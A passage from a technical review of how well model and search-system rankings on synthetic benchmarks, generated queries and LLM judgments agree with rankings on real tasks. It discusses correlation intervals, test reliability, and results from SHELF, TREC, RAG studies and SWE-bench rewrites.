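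Researchers often estimate these intervals with a *bootstrap*. For 24 models, a program draws 24 times from the list, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This interval shows how much the correlation depends on which models were in the study. Resampling the tasks shows how much it depends on which tasks were used.

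*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) ranked 12 models on their forecasts for simulated call centres and for 33 real organisational changes, and found a rho of 0.92 between the two rankings. The interval, from 0.50 to 0.92, comes from resampling the real cases. It leaves out part of the uncertainty because it treats the benchmark ranking and the set of models as fixed. The top of the ranking also changed more than 0.92 may suggest, as the model in second place on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes.

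Resampling pairs of models instead of models makes the interval much too narrow. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has 703 pairs, but they all come from 38 models, and one unusual model affects 37 pairs. The study therefore resamples the models. Even then, the interval may be too narrow when several models are closely related. SHELF's panel includes three sizes of BGE and three of E5, and models from the same family probably share strengths and weaknesses. Resampling whole families would be more cautious.

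Rankings can also vary between runs because SHELF's clustering task, in which a program sorts documents into groups, depends on a random starting point. Bommarito ran each model from five starting points and used the median score. Rankings from different starting points typically correlated at 0.99 on SHELF but 0.93 on the Gutenberg passages. Using only one run on Gutenberg could therefore have lowered the agreement with SHELF for reasons unrelated to synthetic text.

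Ties matter most on small tests, where many models get the same number right. Suppose A and B had tied on the real tasks in the five-model example. Of the ten pairs, eight would agree, one would disagree and one would be tied. The basic tau would be (8 − 1)/10 = 0.70. Tau-b, which corrects for ties, divides by √(10 × 9) instead and gives 0.74. Pairwise accuracy would be 80% if the tie counts as an error, 85% if it counts as half correct and 89% if it is dropped. For rho, tied models usually share the average of their ranks, as in *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for search models. Studies with many ties should report which rule they used.

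### Why noise lowers the agreement

Noise in either test weakens the correlation, even if both would rank the models identically given unlimited tasks. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from lasting differences between models. If the errors on the two tests are independent, then approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

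Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. A score near 50% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, so half the variance in observed scores is noise and the reliability is 0.5. Two such tests would correlate at only about 0.5 even if they measured the same thing. With 400 tasks each, the standard error would halve and the correlation would rise to 0.8. This calculation applies to scores, but noise affects ranks in much the same way.

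For a single pair of models, how often two tests agree depends on the gap between the models. If the true gap equals the standard error of the measured gap, each test ranks the better model first 84% of the time, and two independent tests agree on the order 73% of the time. If the gap is twice the standard error, they agree 96% of the time. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, uses similar reasoning to calculate how large two benchmarks must be to agree. As the benchmarks grow, the remaining disagreement depends increasingly on the pair of models that is hardest to separate.

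The agreement between model rankings on two separate sets of real tasks is a fairer standard for a synthetic ranking than a perfect match. If the two real rankings correlate at 0.80, a synthetic ranking that correlates with them at 0.78 is nearly as good as one from more real data. If the real rankings correlate at 0.96, a synthetic ranking at 0.78 falls clearly short.

*BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for finding test questions relevant to a given skill, uses a version of this yardstick. It repeatedly draws two samples from the original benchmark, each as large as the set under test, and measures how well their rankings agree. The sizes need to match because rankings from two small real sets would agree poorly, which would make the synthetic set look too good. The expected agreement also depends on the kind of data. *Benchmark^2* (2026) found a tau of 0.99 between two maths olympiad benchmarks,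 but that is little guide to how closely two sets of library records should agree.

### SHELF as a full example

Bommarito's study has most of what a good comparison needs. It ranked 24 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, along with simple word-count methods. The reference rankings came from the Gutenberg passages and the LCSHBench catalogue records, and the intervals came from resampling the models 2,000 times. The table shows how closely the rankings agree on the task of naming subjects. Its last column converts tau into the number of model pairs, out of 276, that the two rankings put in opposite order.

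| Comparison | Rho | 95% interval | Tau | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF and Gutenberg | 0.870 | 0.61–0.98 | 0.761 | 33 |
| SHELF and LCSHBench | 0.765 | 0.43–0.96 | 0.645 | 49 |
| Gutenberg and LCSHBench | 0.958 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.841 | 22 |

The rankings from the two natural collections agreed better with each other than either did with SHELF's, even though one collection contains old books and the other modern catalogue records. Bommarito notes that the intervals overlap, so the table doesn't establish a difference. Because all three correlations use the same models, a stronger test than overlap would be to calculate the difference between two correlations in every resample and see how often it falls below zero.

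The shortfall may mean that SHELF measures something slightly different from the natural collections, or it may be an accident of which 24 models were compared. Both explanations are more likely than noise in the test items. The natural collections correlate at 0.958, so neither can be very noisy, and SHELF's test set of 12,504 documents is larger than either. Words that reveal a document's label don't seem to cause the shortfall either, since removing them slightly lowered SHELF's agreement with the natural collections, to 0.831 and 0.748.

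Bommarito also wrote down a decision rule before running most of the comparisons. Two rankings counted as agreeing if rho was at least 0.6 and its interval lay above zero. The rule required at least three of the four types of subject task to pass this test against both natural collections, and all four passed.

| Task | Rho with Gutenberg | Rho with LCSHBench |
|---|---|---|
| Name the subject | 0.870 | 0.765 |
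| Find documents on the same subject | 0.813 | 0.898 |
| Group documents by subject | 0.916 | 0.950 |
| Judge whether two documents share a subject | 0.907 | 0.942 |

Fixing a rule in advance prevents a researcher from choosing a threshold that the results happen to pass. Bommarito had already seen how a smaller group of models did at naming subjects, so the rule was a real test only for the other three tasks. Those tasks reuse the same labels, documents and models, and Bommarito doesn't count them as independent confirmations.

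The passing threshold, a rho of 0.6, was also fairly low. For typical data, it means that the two rankings agree on about 71% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. That may be enough to discard the worst models, but not to choose between the best two. When Bommarito removed three weak models, all eight correlations still passed, but the lowest fell from 0.765 to 0.655, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93.

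### Judging leaderboards by predictive validity

A more ambitious proposal is to make this kind of check a routine part of every leaderboard. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, argue that leaderboards for AI agents should rank them by *predictive validity*, meaning how well their ranks on the benchmark forecast their ranks elsewhere. They describe three tests, from mildest to hardest:

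1. Split the benchmark at random and compare the rankings on the two parts.
2. Rank the agents on every type of equipment but one, such as chillers and compressors, then test them on the type left out, such as hydraulic pumps.
3. Reword the tasks without changing their meaning, rename the equipment, shift the dates or add irrelevant details.

The paper's argument that current leaderboards mislead holds only if rankings carry over poorly enough that rho is below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests. A second condition, closer to a buyer's problem, is that agents from the top three drop out of the top five in at least 10% of trials. Because these conditions are set in advance, the argument can be refuted. But nobody has run the full study yet, and all three tests are within one benchmark, so passing them wouldn't show that the ranking predicts results in a working plant.

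The proposed score for each agent is less convincing than the tests. It is the agent's average result minus penalties for uneven results and for changes in rank across the tests. An agent that rises in rank on unfamiliar tasks would therefore lose points, just as one that falls would. The paper leaves the penalty weights to later experiments.

### The 149-team competition

The main evidence in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* comes from a competition on industrial maintenance tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika et al., 2026) compares the teams' results on the 11 tasks used for the public leaderboard with their results on 11 hidden tasks. Although 149 teams registered, the comparison covers only 20 entries in the planning track and 13 in the execution track. Rho was 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for execution.

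A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for rho. It converts rho to *z* = ½ ln((1 + rho)/(1 − rho)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and converts the results back to rho. For execution, *z* is −0.131 and the margin is 0.620, so the limits before converting back are −0.751 and 0.489.

| Track | Entries | Rho | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 0.69 | 0.36 to 0.87 |
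| Execution | 13 | −0.13 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

The execution result is compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a moderate positive one, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* rightly calls it only suggestive. The planning interval just includes the threshold of 0.85. Both intervals may be too narrow, since the same formula gives 0.72 to 0.94 for SHELF and Gutenberg, where the bootstrap gave 0.61 to 0.98. The competition paper's appendix reports a planning correlation of 0.62 instead of 0.69. Its p-value fits 11 teams rather than 20, so the lower figure may cover only the teams that completed both tracks.

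Much of the disagreement could be noise. With 11 tasks, each task is worth about 9 points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 15 points. In execution, the public leader fell from eight correct tasks to five, while two other teams rose from five to seven. Changes this large are unsurprising with so few tasks. The 13 execution entries had only five different public scores, so at least 11 of the 78 pairs were tied.

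The organisers also entered each team's best public submission, and some teams had made dozens. The best score from many attempts is usually partly luck, which may help explain why planning scores fell by 11.3 points on average on the hidden tasks. Execution scores fell by only 1.4 points, so this kind of luck can't fully explain the results in both tracks.

The competition did not compare synthetic tasks with real ones. The same organisers set the public and hidden tasks, and most were closely related. For example, one public task was to identify which faults of a particular chiller its supply temperature could reveal, and a hidden task was to identify which faults its temperature sensors could reveal. Every entry also used the same language model, so the ranking compared prompts and code rather than models. The result is a good reason to be cautious about small leaderboards, but it provides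 almost no evidence about whether model rankings on synthetic queries carry over to real work.

### What more tasks cannot fix

Adding tasks would have made the competition's rankings more stable, but it doesn't remove every kind of error. An agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Some models work better with one scaffold than another, so if a leaderboard uses a single scaffold, the models that suit it will have an advantage no matter how many tasks are added.

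Hardy and colleagues separated these effects on 22 agent benchmarks. They split the variation in results into parts due to the model, the task, the scaffold and their combinations. In simplified form, the reliability of a model ranking is

*M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *S*/*s* + *R*/(*t* × *s*)),

where *M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, *T* from models suiting particular tasks, *S* from models suiting particular scaffolds, and *R* from everything else. The benchmark has *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. More tasks shrink the second and fourth terms in the denominator but leave *S*/*s* unchanged.

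Suppose *M* and *S* are both 1, *T* is 10 and *R* is negligible. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.59. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67. Using four scaffolds with 50 tasks would raise it to 0.69.

Hardy and colleagues estimated that, on nine of the benchmarks, unlimited tasks of the same kind would improve the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete agents, with the scaffold fixed, were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. A team can therefore be fairly confident that a rank would hold on similar tasks if it buys the exact agent on the leaderboard, but much less confident if it takes only the model and builds its own software around it.

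These estimates are uncertain because each of the nine benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds. For Online Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between scaffolds was 0.15, but the interval ran from almost zero to 0.58. But the general point follows from the formula and doesn't depend on the exact figures.

Spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks helped more. Hardy and colleagues project that this would raise the reliability of a ranking of general agent ability from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. Their combined estimate of each model's ability also agreed better with the four outside benchmarks than the average score did (mean tau of 0.79 versus 0.46). Three of those four comparisons had only six or seven models, so the improvement in each of the three came from only three or four pairs of models.

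If a generator tends to produce queries that suit certain models, a million more of its queries should measure that advantage more precisely without removing it. Using several generators would average out some of this bias, but not any bias they share. A large synthetic test can therefore have very narrow error bars and still misidentify the best model for real tasks.

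## Results in document search and question answering

A *test collection* for search consists of documents, queries, and *relevance judgments*, which record how well each document answers each query. A language model can write the queries, make the judgments, or do both. Researchers compared these options at TREC, a long-running series of search competitions at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

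### Real and generated queries at TREC

In 2023, teams in TREC's Deep Learning track submitted systems that search 138 million passages from web pages. The organisers tested them on real Bing queries and on generated ones (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track*). To make the generated queries, they drew 1,000 passages at random and used GPT-4 to discard those that made little sense out of context. GPT-4 and a version of T5, a much smaller and older model, then wrote queries that the remaining passages would answer. The organisers picked T5 queries that matched real ones in length and in the number of words they shared with the passage.

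NIST's assessors then rejected queries that looked unreasonable or had too few or too many relevant passages. They kept 18 of 49 GPT-4 queries, 13 of 48 T5 queries and 51 of 147 real ones. The remaining GPT-4 queries averaged 10.7 words, while the T5 and real queries each averaged just under six.

In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues ranked 31 of the systems on the real queries with human judgments. They compared this reference ranking with three rankings on the 31 generated queries, which differed from one another only in the source of the judgments. All the rankings use NDCG@10, which scores systems higher for placing relevant passages among their first ten results, especially near the top.

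| Judgments on the generated queries | Tau with the reference ranking | Pairs reversed, out of 465 |
|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | 0.815 | about 43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.857 | about 33 |
| Sparse: only the source passage counts as relevant | 0.157 | about 196 |

With human judgments, the test differs from the reference only in its queries, and about one in eleven pairs of models changes order. SHELF's rankings agreed less closely with those from either of its natural collections.

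Sparse judgments need no extra labelling, because they count only the passage that a query was generated from as correct. But the assessors found about 40 passages per generated query that contained an answer. A system could rank ten passages that answer the query at the top and still score zero because the source passage was not among them. Chance also affects the results more when there are only 31 queries, with one passage counted as correct for each.

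Single labels don't always fail this badly. In earlier years of the track, crowdworkers had marked a suitable passage for each real query. Craswell and colleagues report that results based on these labels correlated quite well with results from full judgments, and they suspect this was partly because the crowdworkers chose from Bing's top results. When a team generates questions and counts only the source page as correct, the label isn't chosen from a search engine's top results.

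GPT-4 often disagreed with the assessors about individual passages. It gave its top grade to only 28% of the passages that they considered perfectly relevant. It rated 55% of passages as at least related to the query, compared with 29% for the assessors. The ranking of systems probably changed little because this leniency raised the scores of good and bad systems alike. GPT-4's judgments produced slightly better agreement than human judgments, but the difference is only about ten pairs and could easily be due to chance.

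Other collections also suggest that a model can replace human judges without changing the ranking much:

- Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SynDL*, had GPT-4 judge passages for 1,988 queries from five years of the track, about three quarters of them real. For 37 systems from 2019, tau with the human-judged ranking was 0.857. The best 2023 system's NDCG@10 rose from 0.70 to 0.91, but the top five systems kept their order.
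- In *STCALIR* (2026), a collection of Algerian legal documents, partly synthetic judgments ranked 11 systems with a tau of 0.82 to 0.89 against human judgments.
- *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports values of 0.90 or more for 16 systems. It cites a convention in search research that treats two rankings as equivalent from 0.9 upwards. The TREC rankings on generated queries fall short of that.

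The TREC comparison of 31 systems is also narrower than it sounds, because three research groups submitted 30 of them and two systems had identical scores. On the full set of queries, NDCG@10 ranged from 0.24 to 0.70, wide enough to make much of the order easy to reproduce. Nobody split the real queries in half to see how well the rankings from each half would agree. The real queries were unusually tidy too, because a filter had kept only the 10% to 20% of English Bing queries that a short passage might answer. The filter was meant to remove searches for a particular website, a recipe or something to buy.

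### Whether generated tests favour related systems

Many of the TREC systems used GPT models or T5, so they might have an advantage on queries or judgments from the same family. Three papers looked for this advantage in the same 18 GPT-4 queries and came to different conclusions. Rahmani and colleagues (2024) found little or no favouritism. Craswell and colleagues found that GPT-4 queries slightly overestimated GPT-based systems, while T5 queries hardly favoured T5-based ones. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that GPT-based systems consistently benefited from GPT-4 queries or GPT-4 judgments. All of these conclusions come from looking at scatter plots.

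The reanalysis also includes a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each system its own baseline. It covers 5,740 scores, one for each combination of 35 systems, 82 queries and two judges (GPT-4 and the human assessors). Scores were generally higher with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows how much larger or smaller this increase was for particular systems and queries, with standard errors in brackets. MAP is another search score that covers more of the result list than NDCG@10.

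| Extra effect of GPT-4 as judge | MAP | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| On GPT-based systems | +0.032 (0.012) | +0.018 (0.016) |
| On T5-based systems | −0.001 (0.014) | +0.008 (0.019) |
| On systems using both | −0.027 (0.011) | +0.003 (0.015) |
| On queries that GPT-4 wrote | +0.026 (0.013) | −0.040 (0.018) |

The first three rows compare each kind of system with systems that use neither GPT nor T5. GPT-based systems gained a little on MAP but not clearly on NDCG. Systems that combine GPT with T5 lost almost as much on MAP, although a judge biased towards systems built on related models would be expected to help them too. For queries that GPT-4 wrote, the MAP and NDCG differences have opposite signs. Together, these results are only weak evidence that the judge has such a bias.

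None of these estimates shows whether GPT-4's *queries* favour GPT-based systems. With human judges, scores on GPT-4's queries were an estimated 0.030 higher on MAP and 0.059 higher on NDCG than on the other queries, but the statistical model has no term for whether GPT-based systems gained more than the rest. According to the paper, systems of all kinds scored higher on synthetic queries, whereas Craswell and colleagues found the T5 queries harder than real ones.

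Even with a better statistical model, 82 queries would be too few to detect a small bias of GPT-4 queries toward GPT-based systems. If the lead of these systems over the others varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between their average lead on 18 GPT-4 queries and on 51 real ones would have a standard error of about 0.04. Only a bias above about 0.08 would then be distinguishable from chance, and the track's two best systems were 0.01 apart. The published standard errors for query effects are probably also too small, because the regression has no baseline for each query and so treats 35 scores on one unusually easy query as largely separate evidence.

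Xu and colleagues' translation tests, in which each generator ranked itself first, remain stronger evidence of favouritism. The effect may be smaller in search because search systems choose among existing passages instead of writing their own text.

### Search settings and language models in RAG

Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) found in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* that synthetic questions were a much better guide to choosing a RAG system's search settings than to choosing its language model.

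The researchers compared synthetic and human benchmarks on four sets of documents. SQuAD and ASQA are public datasets of questions about Wikipedia articles. Launchpad and Sales contain real questions that people asked two internal chatbots at the software company Pega. Each human benchmark had between 94 and 100 questions. GPT-4o wrote 100 synthetic questions with reference answers for each set of documents, and the researchers deliberately left them unfiltered.

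In the search experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers. The four systems differed in how much text they fetched: at most one chunk of a document, at most five, at most ten, or the ten best matches, however weak. In the language-model experiment, the search settings stayed the same while the model varied among GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model, which was missing from the Sales test.

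When only the search settings varied, the synthetic and human rankings mostly agreed. Average tau was 0.84 using BLEU, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of the reference answer. It was 0.67 using either ROUGE, another measure of overlap, or a measure of similarity in meaning. When the language model varied, tau was often low and sometimes negative. It was high for a few combinations of dataset and measure, but these followed no consistent pattern.

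Four systems form only six pairs, so a tau of 0.67 means that the two rankings differ in the order of one pair. A random ranking would score at least that high one time in six. The averages over four datasets are better evidence than any single value, but the researchers reported no significance tests because there were so few systems.

The ranking in the search experiment may also have been easier to reproduce. Fetching more text generally helped on both human and synthetic questions, so any benchmark that shows this effect gets much of the order right. *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, whose generated questions favoured a slower hybrid search, compared systems that match words differently, and the wording of a query affects that comparison much more.

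Even in the search experiment, the average tau was only 0.08 for context precision, which measures whether the most useful text comes first. On synthetic questions, context precision was high for every setting because the best-matching chunk was usually enough to answer the question. But on most of the human benchmarks, the system limited to one chunk did clearly worse, so a designer relying on the synthetic scores might have set the system to retrieve too little text.

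Van Elburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why the rankings of language models disagreed:

- *Question style.* The synthetic questions were simpler and more specific. One asked which award a named actor won at a particular film festival, while a human question asked how many state parks there are in Virginia, which depends on the year. Models may differ more in how they handle vague questions.
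- *Task mismatch.* Human reference answers averaged 4 words in SQuAD and 204 in Sales, but the synthetic ones varied much less. A model that writes brief answers would therefore be at an advantage on one human benchmark and a disadvantage on another.
- *Generator favouritism.* GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions and answers, and was also one of the models being ranked.

The design can test only part of this. The rankings disagreed even on faithfulness and answer relevance, which don't use reference answers, so the reference answers can't be the whole explanation. If task mismatch were a cause, agreement should be lower on SQuAD and Sales, where the human and synthetic formats differed most. Agreement in the search experiment was slightly lower on SQuAD, but four datasets that differ in many other ways are too few to confirm the cause. Testing favouritism would require a second generator,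 such as Claude, to see whether GPT-4o then ranked lower. To test the effect of style, the experiment would need vaguer versions of the same synthetic questions.

Noise is another possible explanation. If some of the models were nearly equal, even two samples of 100 human questions might have ranked them differently, and the study doesn't measure this. The human benchmarks may also be biased. The reference answers for Launchpad and Sales were the chatbots' answers edited by an expert, so they may favour models that write like those chatbots.

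### How much depends on the generator

Majurski and Matuszek (2025) found in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* that model rankings carried over much better with some question generators than with others. They had 13 models write questions from the passages in 12 existing question-answering datasets. Each generator listed the topics in a passage and wrote a question on each. They then compared model rankings on these questions with those on the datasets' human-written questions. The table shows Spearman's rho between the two rankings for some of the generators.

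| Generator | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Five models combined | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The smallest model wrote poor multiple-choice questions, but more capable models didn't always write better tests. Some generators, including GPT-4.1 mini and Phi-4, wrote very long questions, which models answered more accurately. Majurski and Matuszek think the extra detail helps a model recall the answer. Every model scored close to 100% on GPT-4.1 mini's multiple-choice questions, so tiny differences determined their ranking.

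They also write that their findings are the same for multiple-choice and open-ended questions. But agreement was lower on open-ended questions for 10 of the 13 generators, and for the five models combined it fell from 0.91 to 0.61. The lower figure is more relevant to a RAG system, whose users don't choose from four options, but it is very uncertain. If the comparison covers 13 models, as the reported values suggest, the standard approximation gives an interval from about 0.09 to 0.87.

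Llama 4 Maverick had rewritten most of the human-written questions to make sense without the passage, and had added wrong options for the multiple-choice version. This could have helped Maverick rank first as a generator, although Majurski and Matuszek report that using other models for the rewriting made very little difference.

A separate test avoids this problem. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote questions from free textbooks in six subjects, and the researchers compared model results on these questions with results on the same subjects in MMLU-Pro, an established knowledge test. Rho was 0.83, even though nobody had matched the topics. The researchers checked 120 of the generated questions by hand and found that 111 had correct answers and the textbook fully supported 104. They say the method is not yet suitable for evaluating the most capable models.

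Changing the prompt or source text can also affect the ranking, even with the same generator. In *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied searches for something whose name the user has forgotten, such as a film. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic queries from Wikipedia pages. The real queries came from question-and-answer websites, with machine translations of English queries added where there were too few. For 27 search systems in each language, average tau ranged from 0.61 to 0.75 in Chinese, 0.58 to 0.74 in Korean and 0.44 to 0.55 in Japanese, depending on the prompt and source.

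Instructions in English gave better agreement than translated ones in all four Japanese comparisons and worse agreement in all four Chinese ones, so a prompt that works in one language may be a poor choice in another. He and colleagues used these same correlations to choose the best set-up for each language, so those for the chosen set-ups are probably a little too high.

The choice of correlation measure can reverse which prompt looks better. With Japanese pages from the full set, the correlation between real and synthetic scores was 0.95 for translated instructions and 0.89 for English ones, but tau was 0.45 for the translated instructions and 0.55 for the English ones. As with KCSAT-ML, a few extreme systems can inflate the correlation between scores. Kruff, Bernard and Schaer (2026), in *Validating Search Query Simulations*, say it is an open question how to validate simulated users.

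### Broad families and close competitors

Synthetic queries can put search methods in roughly the right order but still misplace individual systems. In *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) tested methods for finding a suitable AI agent among nearly 10,000 on public platforms. They used GPT-5.2 to write 2,952 tasks based on the agents' documentation, then ran candidate agents to see which could do each task.

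To check whether the AgentSearchBench results were realistic, Wu and colleagues took 200 queries from two other benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions) and Finance Agent (financial research tasks). These queries are not requests from people looking for an agent. Wu and colleagues conclude that scores fall on the realistic queries while methods keep their relative order. The published NDCG@20 scores support this only for broad families of methods.

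| Search method | Generated tasks | Humanity's Last Exam | Finance Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRet (trained to find tools) | 0.289 | 0.225 | 0.198 |
| BGE (dense) | 0.261 | 0.194 | 0.233 |
| Tool-Embed (trained to find tools) | 0.257 | 0.174 | 0.117 |
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.227 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| ColBERT (dense) | 0.205 | 0.071 | 0.044 |
| E5-Mistral (based on a language model) | 0.153 | 0.070 | 0.138 |
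| SPLADE (word-based) | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.067 |

ToolRet and BGE beat both word-based methods on all three sets. But across all seven methods, tau between the generated tasks and the realistic queries is 0.81 for Humanity's Last Exam and only 0.43 for Finance Agent. BM25 is close behind BGE on the generated tasks but loses most of its score on the realistic queries. A likely reason is that tasks written from an agent's documentation repeat the documentation's wording.

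The judgments may also have favored BM25. To save money, Wu and colleagues generally ran only the 20 agents that a mixture of BM25, BGE and ToolRet ranked highest for each generated task. If another method found a good agent outside that group, the agent could count as irrelevant. As in the TREC test with sparse judgments, incomplete labels can change a ranking even if the queries are good.

Chroma, which makes the ChromaDB database, compared embedding models on live and generated queries for a chatbot at Weights & Biases, a machine-learning tools company, using the live queries as the reference. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, gives the results for four models as Recall@10, the share of relevant documents that appear in the first ten results.

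| Embedding model | Real queries | Generated queries |
|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large | 0.670 | 0.679 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.552 | 0.602 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.511 | 0.532 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.439 | 0.530 |

The models rank in the same order on generated and real queries, so a team that used the generated queries to pick the top model would have chosen correctly. But a team deciding whether to replace text-embedding-3-small, the chatbot's original model, with the Jina model would have been misled. The Jina model scored 7.2 points higher than text-embedding-3-small on real queries but only 0.2 points higher on generated ones.

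Agreement among close systems can also vary from year to year. *AutoSim* (2026) compares NIST's rankings of conversational search systems with rankings from a simulated user. Tau was 0.65 for 14 systems. Among the six systems closest in quality, it was 0.33 on the 2023 data (10 of 15 pairs in the same order as NIST's) and 0.87 on the 2024 data (14 of 15). With so few pairs, chance could account for much of the change, so good agreement among close systems in one year does not reliably predict good agreement the next.

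## Results for coding agents and workplace tasks

In search, the synthetic part of a test is usually the query. Many coding benchmarks use real problems but describe them in words that few users would type to an agent. SWE-bench, the best-known family of these benchmarks, takes problems that people reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The agent gets the report and the project's files, and passes if its changes satisfy tests that it hasn't seen. The reports tend to be thorough because they were written for other programmers, whereas a developer using an agent may just paste an error message and type "fix".

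### Turning bug reports into user requests

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) began *RealSWE* by measuring how different the two kinds of text are. They took their real requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They kept the first request in each session if it asked for new code or a fix, which gave 1,589 requests. More than half of these weren't the user's own words, but mostly plans written by an agent or text inserted by a tool. Removing them left 718 requests.

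They compared these with 1,229 problem statements from two versions of the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 Python tasks that professional developers have checked, and SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks from larger projects. GPT-5.4 labelled the information in each text.

| Information in the text | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: what should happen instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
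| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fixes: software versions and environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| New features: why the user wants the feature | 8.9% | 96.1% |

Of the real requests, 88% stated the problem with at most a few extras, such as links, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. 87% of real requests were casual in tone, while 94% of benchmark problems were formal.

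Kim and colleagues then made several versions of each benchmark task. They sorted the original sentences by type of information, left out selected types, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the rest as casual instructions. The code, the correct fix and the tests stayed the same, so only the request could affect the scores. This method required problem statements with every type of information, so the researchers had to add details of the software environment to 101 bug reports. After quality checks, they had 381 task families (192 bug fixes and 189 new features). The "realistic" set uses one version from each family. About 73% of these requests contain only the problem and 27% also include other information, in line with SWE-chat.

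Other researchers, including Garg, Steenhoek and Huang in *Saving SWE-Bench*, had already rewritten SWE-bench requests to sound as if users wrote them. According to Kim and colleagues, the *Saving SWE-Bench* rewrite changed several features of the requests at once, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the scores.

### How the ranking changed

Seven models attempted the original and realistic versions three times each, using the same simple agent software. The table shows the percentage of tasks they solved.

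| Model | Original | Realistic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 |

Scores fell by 6.4 points on average. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The other 19 of the 21 model pairs kept their order, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.81. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first on both versions, so choosing the top model in the original ranking would also have given the best score on the other version.

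The evidence for MiMo's rise is weaker than it looks. Kim and colleagues report that the gap between MiMo and Qwen shifted by 3.7 points in MiMo's favour, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 7.3. The shift is statistically significant, but it doesn't establish that MiMo is better on realistic requests, where it leads by only half a point. The average scores in the table imply a shift of only 1.5 points. The 3.7-point figure comes from counting a task as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded. The researchers also chose this pair from 21 possible pairs without correcting for the choice, which matters when the p-value is 0.04.

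The price difference is much clearer, at about 16 cents per realistic task for Qwen and 6.5 cents for MiMo. A buyer who chose Qwen for its one-point lead on the original tasks would have paid about 2.5 times as much for no measurable benefit.

All seven models kept the same order on new features, but on bug fixes DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from second to fifth, with its score dropping from 56.2 to 44.4. The average loss was also larger for bug fixes, at 9.1 points compared with 3.7 for new features. A likely reason is that a feature request has to describe the desired result, while a bug report can leave it out.

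The gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 19.8 to 15.8 points, partly because stronger models had more successes to lose. If every model had lost the average 13.6% of its score, the gap would have narrowed to 17.1 points. Bunching of scores near zero explains little of the narrowing, because the gap also shrank in log-odds, from 0.82 to 0.68. Among the four models from Qwen3.7 Plus to MiMo V2.5, the range widened from 1.7 to 3.3 points, but a model's score typically varied by about a point between runs, so this could be chance.

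### Missing information matters more than style

To find out why scores fell, Kim and colleagues removed one type of information at a time for four of the models. The table shows some of these steps for bug fixes.

| Version of the request | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiMo V2.5 Pro | MiMo V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.4 | 56.2 | 54.9 | 54.5 |
| All information, casual style | 57.8 | 56.4 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
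| Problem and desired behaviour | 56.6 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 52.8 |
| Problem only | 48.1 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 45.7 |

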